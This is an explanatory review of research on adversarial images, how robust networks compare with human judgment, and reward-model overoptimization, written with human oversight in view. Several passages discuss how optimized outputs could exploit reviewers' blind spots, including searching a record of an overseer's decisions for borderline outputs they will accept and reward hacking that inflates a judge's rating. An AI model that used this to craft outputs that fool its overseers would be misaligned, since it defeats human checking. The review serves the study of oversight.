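The team called an image a success if people also disagreed about it, with each of the two digits getting at least 10% of the answers. Each image got only about six answers, so a single dissenting person was often enough to meet this threshold. The success rate was above 35% for images between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9, but below 3% for images between 7 and 8.

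Wei and colleagues also tried, with some success, to control which person saw which digit. They recorded about 500 answers from each of 18 people in the laboratory and trained a separate classifier to imitate each person. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they then generated about 180 images meant to make one person see one digit and the other person another. The share of images on which the pair split between the two intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first round. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points.

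A person who reads a shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 as a 7 hasn't made a mistake, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether optimized images can overturn a clear judgment. It is more relevant to borderline cases. In principle, someone with a record of an overseer's past decisions could search for borderline outputs that the overseer is likely to accept. Wei and colleagues also cite work in which small perturbations made with robust networks disrupted people's classifications much more strongly than ordinary ones.

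### Do people notice the changes?

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four with changes of at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels per pixel.

Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. A majority noticed perturbations of 4 levels, and the detection rate at 8 levels was over 80%. Four fifths of the images were perturbed, so always answering "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. Participants evidently didn't do this, because they would have caught the smallest perturbations too.

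The threshold depends on the pictures and the attack. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a smaller test using photographs of faces, with noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's likeness. Volunteers identified the perturbed image 88.3% of the time with 16 levels of noise and 60.8% of the time with 8, but did no better than chance with 4.

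Some attacks have no limit on how much a pixel can change. They recolour parts of a picture or redraw it with a diffusion model, and their developers often describe the results as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on 346 people, who each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). People rated the altered images clearly lower than the real ones for all six attacks.

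An attack's success at fooling the target network did not predict how well it escaped notice. The NCF attack succeeded on 92% of attempts, but people rated its images −1.69 on average because of their garish colours. AdvPP, the attack people found hardest to spot, averaged −0.52 and succeeded on only 8% of attempts. Because the network was robust, attacks may have needed more conspicuous changes to fool it than to fool an ordinary network.

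Subtler attacks also made people more suspicious of real photographs. Real photographs had average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the six experiments, but averaged 0.59 when shown among AdvPP images. Participants in the AdvPP experiment also took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in those four experiments. An overseer who must look for subtle changes may therefore work more slowly and doubt more of the real images.

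### Noticing a change and resisting it

People can miss a perturbation and still be influenced by it. At 2 levels, Veerabadran and colleagues found a reliable bias in people's choices, while Redgrave and Czajka's participants detected perturbations poorly. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different pictures and attacks, but it fits participants' reports that their choices felt arbitrary. A reviewer's sense of having judged an image independently is therefore weak evidence that they did.

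Noticing a change doesn't necessarily protect people either. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) optimized photographs of products, houses, hotel rooms and job candidates with visible edits, such as twilight lighting for houses and business clothes for job candidates. An image editor repeatedly altered each photograph, guided by the preferences of a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text.

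The team then asked people to choose between photographs of two different items, such as two hotel rooms, each either original or edited. People chose the originals about 30% of the time and the optimized versions 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the optimization method. This shift is far larger than with faint noise, but most of it came from a single round of editing with an instruction such as to make the product more appealing, which produced choice rates of 56% to 62%. Further optimization added 13 points with one method (statistically significant), about 7 points with another (not quite significant), and nothing with the third.

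These choices are also not clearly mistakes. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits add features with real value, and a person may reasonably prefer a hotel room with better furniture. An edit that only changes the lighting makes the picture more attractive but leaves the room the same. The team tried to counter such effects by having a model even out irrelevant differences between the two images before anyone compared them. After three rounds, people chose the optimized version less often.

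### Outside the laboratory

Noticing optimization is probably harder in real oversight than it was in these experiments. Participants knew that some images were altered, had usually seen examples, and saw altered images at least half the time. Fazlija and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed a practice test on spotting edits. An overseer may see altered images only rarely, in which case even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are altered, and a reviewer catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the ordinary ones. The reviewer will flag 80 altered images and 990 ordinary ones, so fewer than one flag in 13 will be correct.

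Overseers may find it easier in practice to keep their own judgment unaffected, at least by faint noise. They normally see an image for longer than 63 milliseconds, and they can usually answer that neither of two omelettes looks like a cat. But the noise in these experiments was designed to fool networks, with at most a rough model of the eye, and attacks designed with data from human viewers might work better. The experiments were also short, so they don't show how reviewing optimized images for months affects people. So far, the evidence gives little reason to think that faint noise will make an attentive reviewer misidentify a clear picture, but more reason for concern about reviewers who must choose quickly between two nearly identical ones.

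## If a network's label looks absurd, does the network lack competence?

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people are often too quick to infer a lack of competence from an odd answer, which can come from the conditions of a test as well as from missing knowledge. For example, a network that labels a golden blob "bagel" with over 99% confidence may have learned what a bagel is, even though it seems not to have.

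The argument uses Noam Chomsky's distinction, from linguistics, between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Perhaps they drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

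Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the word "knowing," which may sound too human for a network. They also point out that performance can mislead in both directions, since an anxious student may fail a test despite knowing the material, and a student who cheats may pass without knowing it. In their view, people who evaluate language models watch for models that succeed without competence but overlook competent models that fail.

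### What makes a comparison fair?

Firestone advises removing differences in test conditions between humans and networks before interpreting a difference in their behaviour. Elsayed and colleagues reduced one such difference, eyesight, by adding a rough model of the eye to their networks.

A label can also look absurd because AlexNet has to choose among 1,000 labels and cannot answer "a golden blob" or "looks like a bagel but isn't one". Its confidence is relative, since the figures for all the labels must add up to 100%. A 99% score for "bagel" means that the label fits far better than the other 999, but it may still fit poorly. Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, though how closely people then agree with the network is disputed.

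A fair comparison between people and networks sometimes requires giving each a different version of the task. Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognize an airplane from a small patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but fail abruptly when the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which suggested that people rely on discrete features and networks do not. But the patches came from experiments on people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also tried patches selected by the network's own responses, and its accuracy on these dropped just as sharply. The apparent difference in kind disappeared, but people and networks still needed different patches, and that difference matters more for predicting a network's answers.

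In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test.

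Networks sometimes fail even when the comparison with people is fair. Firestone cites an experiment in which Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. Poor human eyesight can't explain the gap, because people did better. People and networks also chose between the same two answers, and the task does not seem tailored to people, since ducklings and insects can do similar ones. Firestone concluded that these networks really lacked the ability.

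That verdict applies to particular networks and ways of training them. Funke and colleagues later argued that feedback connections, which such networks lack, might not be necessary for tasks of this kind. Firestone had already mentioned an early version of their work, calling its solution inefficient brute force.

Another of Firestone's defences of network competence is less convincing for oversight. Many networks label a picture of a cat with elephant-skin texture "elephant". Researchers retrained such networks on pictures whose texture was useless for telling the categories apart, and the networks then labelled by shape. This shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks had a hidden ability to use it. An overseer has to judge the network in use.

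### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

A fair test can show that a strange answer is less strange than it seemed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that a network's response to a meaningless-looking perturbation can contribute to its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, such as cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1), a feature is useful if it correlates with the category:

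E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over pictures. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Suppose cat photographs average one brightness level above the mean along some pattern scattered over thousands of pixels, and dog photographs average one level below. A program that averages over the whole pattern can separate the two reliably, because random variation mostly cancels out. But an attacker who can change every pixel by four levels can move a cat from +1 to −3, past the typical dog at −1. The shape of the ears would survive the same attack. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, without favoring the ears.

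To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, the team built a training set in which almost nothing else was useful:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training picture they chose a wrong target category, either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, turns every dog into "frog".
3. They perturbed the picture slightly until the classifier gave it the target label.
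4. They replaced the correct label with the target label. To a person, the result is a normal photograph of a dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into broad categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test photographs |
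|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the best evidence, even though its figures are the lowest. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer, so a network that learned only from visible shapes would label real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network could reach 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations. A pattern that means nothing to people can therefore predict real categories in unaltered photographs.

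This also helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up similar non-robust features. When the team trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, the first network's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. The team rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features a robust network used, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some resistance to attack. This result has held up less well. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with perturbations of up to 8 levels, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial images. They found that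 the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features.

### Features, bugs and leaks

The online journal Distill invited comments on the paper and published six of them with the team's replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters who were sceptical at first rebuilt the mislabelling experiment and got the same effect. The comments were mostly about how to interpret that effect.

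One of the two, Goh (2019), suspected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features and trained on the randomly labelled pictures scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so robust features may explain part of the 63.3%. When trained on the fixed-rule pictures, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the network's accuracy after training on those pictures.

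The other, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that some adversarial images contain no useful features. The method searches for a perturbation that makes one network answer "frog" while ten others, trained identically from different random starting values, still answer "dog". These images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images from the standard method fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new images. The network trained on them got only 2.5% of real test photographs right, and on 75.9% it gave the label that the fixed rule assigned to the visible object. It had learned to call things that look like dogs "frogs", as a person would have from the same pictures.

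The original team accepted this. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they said they had never meant to claim that adversarial images can't be bugs, only that fixing bugs would not get rid of all adversarial images.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the effect doesn't need perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, along with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels then read real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels pass on information about the first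 network, which had learned from correct ones.

The original team agreed that something like this happens, but argued that the new network can be useful only if the features passed on to it are useful. They suggested that the half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". The label is wrong, but the association behind it helps identify real frogs. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's labels came from a trained network's answers too, yet the new network did not recover the trained network's ability. On either account, a set of absurd labels can carry much information about real categories.

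Each kind of adversarial image is more common under some attacks than others. Crawford and colleagues compared a network with four copies trained from different random starting values, and treated a perturbation as a bug if it hardly changed the copies' answers. A sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs when the perturbations were very small, but most successful attacks with larger perturbations used features that the copies had also learned.

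### Signal, noise or artifact?

A pattern that predicts categories is more than noise, but it may still be one that nobody would want a network to rely on. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, an early version of the essay published as *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, proposes a third possibility, that such a pattern may be an artifact. An artifact is a by-product of how a method processes its input, and it can be informative. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light and roughly where it is, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody at the scene would have seen it. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably indicates where the jump is, even though it misrepresents the signal's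 value there.

Non-robust features might be artifacts in this sense, or they might be real properties that human senses miss. People's failure to see them doesn't establish which. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald found so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it. People generalize from the first description and not the second, which W. V. Quine explained by saying that evolution shaped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner sees this as a practical reason to trust human categories, but it leaves open whether other categories would work as well or better. Protein folding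 may be a case where they would, since networks have predicted it better than methods built on principles that people find intuitive.

Buckner suggests three ways to make progress:

- Researchers could sort these features into types and trace how each arises. Goh made a start in another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), by distinguishing groups of weak features that are useful in combination from robust features contaminated by a useless, fragile one.
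- They could look for the same feature with very different methods, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any single survey.
- They could intervene. If changing a feature of a protein changes how it folds, the feature is probably not an artifact.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, in effect carried out the second of these checks. They made CIFAR-10 pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, one that uses labels and three that learn from the pictures alone. Under the least favourable method, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary pictures, and those trained on non-robust features kept 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

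So non-robust features transfer fairly well between network designs but badly between training methods. Buckner had anticipated this difficulty. Researchers don't know what to vary until they know what produces a feature. There may also be no sharp line between these features and the ones people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers.

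Buckner adds that whether something is an artifact depends on the purpose. A film director, for example, may want lens flares. Similarly, a green background is a good clue for sorting a particular collection of photographs but a poor one for finding frogs on a road.

### Four combinations

A label can therefore look absurd or sensible whether or not the network that produced it is competent. In the table below, a system counts as competent if the process that produced its answer also works on new cases of the same kind. The example in the second row comes from Millière and Rathkopf.

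| How the answer looks to a person | Competence behind it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | A language model picks the correct verb in sentences nested more deeply than its examples |
| Right | No | A model with a memorized table of sums answers a sum from the table |
| Wrong | Yes | A network labels a perturbed dog "frog" because of a pattern that also predicts real frogs |
| Wrong | No | A network labels a perturbed dog "frog" because of a quirk that freshly trained copies don't share |

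In the verb example, an overseer can err only by being too suspicious, like the people who doubted real photographs after seeing subtly altered ones. The overseer who trusts the memorized sums mistakes memorization for competence. Checking more sums from the same table would only make the overseer more confident, but checking a few sums outside it would expose the mistake.

An overseer who rejects the label "frog" for a perturbed picture of a dog is right about the picture, whether or not the pattern added to it also predicts real frogs. If the pattern does predict real frogs, an overseer who concludes that the network can't recognize frogs underestimates what it can do. That conclusion is correct, however, if competence requires recognizing frogs even when somebody is trying to fool the network.

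When the label comes from a quirk, it is too generous to assume that the network has detected something real that people can't see. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest a way to check. They slightly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with pictures during training. Images from the standard attack kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of those built not to fool other copies of the network went back to the correct one. The second group was an extreme by design, and they think most real cases lie between the two.

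## Does a scorer trained to resist manipulation judge images as people do?

An ordinary classifier gets some of its accuracy from non-robust features, but researchers can train a network so that relying on them no longer helps. Small changes to a picture alter the output of the resulting "robust" network much less often, if at all. People find images optimized against robust networks far more meaningful than those optimized against ordinary ones. This has raised the hope that robust networks also judge images as people do, but an experiment from November 2026 found large disagreements.

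### How adversarial training works

The standard method, adversarial training, comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It aims for network weights θ that do well even on the worst allowed version of each picture:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label and δ a change to the picture. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as up to 4 levels per pixel. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over training pictures. Training alternates between two steps:

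1. The inner search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the most damaging change. It follows the gradient for several steps to raise the loss, and after each step it trims the total change if it exceeds the limit.
2. The outer update pairs the altered picture with its original, correct label and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

The inner search alters an image of a dog until the network classifies it as a frog, but the image keeps the label "dog" when it goes back into training. This teaches the network to disregard the perturbation. In Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment, such images were labelled "frog" instead.

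The method works only if the inner search finds changes that are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits still got more than 89% of the digits right, but their network for the CIFAR-10 photographs got only 46% right. The training also covers only changes within the allowed set S.

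### Why the optimized images look meaningful

A search can raise an ordinary network's score by slightly changing thousands of pixels, which looks like noise to people. Adversarial training removes most of the gain from such changes. To raise an adversarially trained network's score for "bird", the search has to change something that a small attack can't undo, such as the outline of a beak, which people also use to recognize birds.

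McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, found a related difference in models that predict activity in human visual brain areas from a network's features. The models were about equally accurate whichever network they used. But imperceptible perturbations easily shifted the predictions of models built on ordinary networks, and a perturbation designed for one such model often failed on another. Models built on robust networks responded more smoothly to small changes. Perturbations designed for them also worked on other models and changed pictures in ways that made sense to people. These results are about models of the brain, and the researchers left testing the perturbations on real brains to future experiments.

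### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (later renamed *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*), tested whether perturbations made with robust networks also change what people see. They used four versions of the classifier ResNet50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths.

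Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change in every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, with values running from 0 to 1. On this scale, two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise begins to interfere with people's recognition at about 30. Studies of attacks on networks typically stay at or below 3, according to their demonstration page, but they went up to 30. Spread evenly over a picture, a perturbation of 30 changes each colour value by about 20 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, slightly more than the 16 levels at which Veerabadran and colleagues' perturbations rarely fooled people.

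The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose the best description from nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" or "crab". In one experiment, the perturbations only had to move a network's answer away from the correct category. With perturbations of size 30 made using a robust network, people chose a different category about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size made using the ordinary network had almost no effect. Results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

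In another experiment, each perturbation targeted a particular category, and people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in photographs from the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect. The robust network's perturbations worked about as well on pictures from the internet and social media (55%). Applying the earlier correction for guessing reduces the 60% to about 55%, whereas AlexNet's fooling images scored 8% when people chose from 48 labels. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but people evidently see the intended category far more often in images made with a robust network.

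A participant who answers "bird" for an altered photograph of a dog may not have made a mistake, since the picture may now look more like a bird. In the experiment, people and the robust network responded to many of the same changes, but people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second copy of the network did for the same disruption. At some perturbation sizes, therefore, the network has often switched labels while most people still see the original animal.

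*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar partial match in monkeys. The researchers used a network to design subtle changes to pictures, meant to raise activity at chosen sites in a late stage of the visual system without affecting neighbouring sites. The intended effect was typically about two and a half times as large as the side effects. The network predicted fairly well which patterns of activity would be easy to produce, but it overestimated both the strength and the precision of the effects.

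### Images a network treats as the same

A network can also ignore visual differences that matter to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences using model metamers. A model metamer produces almost the same activations as a particular photograph at some stage of a network, but the two images may look nothing alike.

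To make a metamer, the team recorded the activations that a photograph, say of a bird, produced at the chosen stage of the network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until it produced the same activations. All later stages match too, so the network also labels the metamer "bird". If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would also see a bird.

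About 20 people took part in each experiment and chose from 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. The team tested ten ordinary vision networks, including some of the best at predicting brain responses. People recognized fewer metamers from later stages, and they did little better than chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from five adversarially trained networks were significantly easier to recognize, though those from late stages were still harder to recognize than photographs.

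Two control experiments tested why adversarial training makes a network's metamers more recognizable to people. Training with random changes as large as the adversarial ones did not bring the same benefit, so exposure to noisy images isn't enough. Requiring an ordinary network's metamers to be smooth helped, but less than adversarial training did.

Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognizable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well, and people recognized one version's metamers much more often. Resistance to attack therefore doesn't fully explain why adversarial training makes a network's optimized images easier for people to recognize.

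Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for more extreme images. For a unit that detects cups, for example, they looked for images that differed as much as possible, at a chosen stage of the network, from a photograph of a cup but still activated the unit about as strongly. The 25 participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose from 12 categories. They recognized images from a robust network significantly more often than images from an ordinary one.

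This advantage shrank as the search moved to deeper stages of the network. Images from the robust network became harder for people to recognize, while those from the ordinary network were easiest at the deepest stage. Six other robust networks, whose accuracy rose and fell much as people's did, give an idea of how much the advantage shrank. They correctly classified 94% of the robust network's images and 22% of the ordinary network's when the search maximized differences between pixels, compared with 89% and 64% at the deepest stage.

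Tausani and colleagues also showed people the images that activated each unit most strongly. People recognized the robust network's images about as often as real photographs, and the ordinary network's much less often. The robust network's mismatch with human judgment appeared only when the researchers examined other images that it treated as cups. Someone who looked only at the images with the strongest activation would conclude that the network classifies images nearly as people do.

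### Making two robust networks disagree

These experiments show that robust networks judge images more like people than ordinary networks do, but not how closely they match people. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) proposed a stricter test. A program searches for an image that two networks label differently, and people then label the same image. People can't agree with both networks, so their answer always counts against at least one, and nobody has to decide in advance what the image shows.

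The first tests used handwritten digits and small photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found that when an ordinary network disagreed with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognizable. This is hard to interpret because classifiers learn to distinguish kinds of object from each other, but not objects from meaningless patterns.

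Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for images that contain something object-like. They used four of the most robust classifiers for ImageNet photographs, two convolutional and two based on self-attention, all trained against changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. For each image they picked two of these networks, f₁ and f₂, and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for f₁ and "race car" for f₂. With A and B as the two targets, the search had to

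minimize −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first network gives its target for image x. If both networks give their targets a probability of 0.9, the total is about 0.2. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 4.6. The search therefore can't succeed by convincing only one network.

It also changed images indirectly, through BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling its training photographs. An evolutionary search adjusted 130 numbers, two of which controlled the mixture of the two target categories, and tried 22 candidates per generation for up to 500 generations. With eight categories and six pairs of networks, the team ran 2,688 searches, plus a few more where too few images qualified, and kept the 1,008 images that divided the networks most sharply.

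Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, which gave ten judgments per image. For each one, they chose between the two target labels with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the labels came from two networks that disagreed.

| What predicts a person's choice | Images | Share of choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four networks | Those optimized against it | 48.6–51.3% |
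| One of the four networks | Those optimized against the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the nine other participants | Those optimized against a given network | 85.0–86.8% |

In the first row, the four networks' scores had to average 50%, because each choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks that an image targets. The experiment could still show whether any network stood out, and none did. To check that it could detect such a network, the team simulated participants who shared one network's preferences and were as consistent as real people. That network predicted 85.5–87.9% of their choices.

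Even on images where all ten participants gave the same answer, the four networks agreed with them only 45–55% of the time, so the low scores don't mean that people were guessing. When participants said they were certain, the networks matched 48–53% of their choices, while the majority of other participants matched about 93%. People usually saw one of the two objects clearly, but for each network, that object was about as likely to be the rival's target as its own. An analysis that took confidence into account found a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks (0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1) and no significant match for the other two.

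The 17 additional networks had no part in creating the images, so the search couldn't exploit their particular weaknesses. They did better than chance, but on average 14 percentage points worse than a single other participant. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so robust networks don't share one consistent way of seeing that differs from the human one.

These figures come from images chosen because robust networks disagree about them, and agreement on ordinary photographs should be much higher. The test may also be somewhat unfair to the four targeted networks, because nobody can optimize images against an individual person in the same way. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have their own weaknesses. The comparison with the 17 other networks avoids most of this problem, since the search targeted neither them nor the participants. But all the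 networks were trained against the same kind of attack, so other definitions of robustness might give different results.

### How both findings can hold

Adversarial training directly constrains a network's labels only near its training pictures. If a photograph shows a lion, every picture within 4 levels per pixel of it should also get the label "lion". The network has to extrapolate to pictures further away, which include most of those that an image generator can produce. People label many of these pictures confidently and consistently.

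The experiments on changing what people see mostly stayed closer to real photographs. Their perturbations went well beyond the training limit, but those of size 30 covered less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. The experiments also required less similarity between the network and people. A robust network can move people's answers towards "bird" if it responds to some of the same features as they do, such as beaks and feathers. To agree with people about an image that is partly lion and partly race car, it must also weigh the lion features against the race car features as people do.

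The purpose of the search also affects the results. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo searched for images that one robust network would label as a bird, and many such images look like birds. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two robust networks disagree. Such a search would probably find the exceptions even if the networks and people agreed about most images. Consistent with this, Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognized one network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks did. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to each network.

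### Can an overseer trust a robust scorer's favourites?

For someone who wants a picture of a lion, a robust classifier is a much better guide than an ordinary one, because the images it scores highest usually look like their labels. This is less certain when the search has a second goal. For the controversial images, the second goal was to get a particular output from another network, and adding it was enough to produce images where the classifier's high confidence didn't match what people saw. Other goals, such as matching a style or leaving something out, might also lead the search to kinds of images that robust training didn't cover, although none of these experiments tested that.

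Robust scorers also create a problem that ordinary ones don't. When the image an ordinary classifier scores highest looks like static, an overseer can see that something has gone wrong. The images a robust network scores highest lack this warning sign. Suppose somebody uses a robust network to alter a photograph of a dog until it looks like a bird, and the task is to identify what was in front of the camera. The network and the overseer may both label it a bird, in which case the overseer's check doesn't catch the error.

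Developers can't use robustness scores to find the network that judges most like people. Among the 17 further networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people, so developers would have to measure agreement directly. A second scorer can also help, as long as the search doesn't use it. Networks the search didn't target predicted people's choices better than the targeted ones did. Four networks predicted 65–72% of choices on images optimized against other networks, but only about 50% when the images were optimized against those four.

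## What happens to quality as outputs are optimized against a reward model?

A reward model, like an image classifier, is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. A search procedure can raise either model's score through features that have little to do with the task.

When an image classifier calls a golden blob a bagel, only the network is wrong, and people can see the mistake. But a reward model learns from people's choices, so it can also learn mistakes that many people make, as happened with a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

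A reward model's score also has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's confidence in "lion" can't exceed 100%. There may always be another output that the reward model scores slightly higher, so developers can keep searching for as long as they choose.

A reward model makes some errors that human judges share and some that they don't. Optimization raises both kinds of error along with real quality. What an overseer can notice depends on how much each of the three contributes to the increase in reward.

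### A model with two kinds of error

The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose a reward model's score for an output is the sum of three parts:

score = quality + shared error + unshared error

The parts are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared error affects a human judge but the unshared error does not, so the judge's impression is quality plus shared error.

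Suppose we draw n outputs at random and keep the one with the highest score. The variances of the three independent parts add up to 3, so the score has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a winning score of about 2.51 × 1.73 ≈ 4.3. Selection depends only on the total and doesn't favour any one part, so each part contributes on average a third of the winning score, about 1.45.

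| Outputs drawn | Winner's score | Judge's impression | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

A judge who rates the best of 100 outputs at 2.9 can tell that it isn't as good as the reward model's score of 4.3 suggests. People usually discover reward hacking, which means scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task well, by noticing this kind of gap. But the judge's rating is still twice the output's true quality, and the judge can't detect that error or uncover it by asking a second judge with the same blind spot.

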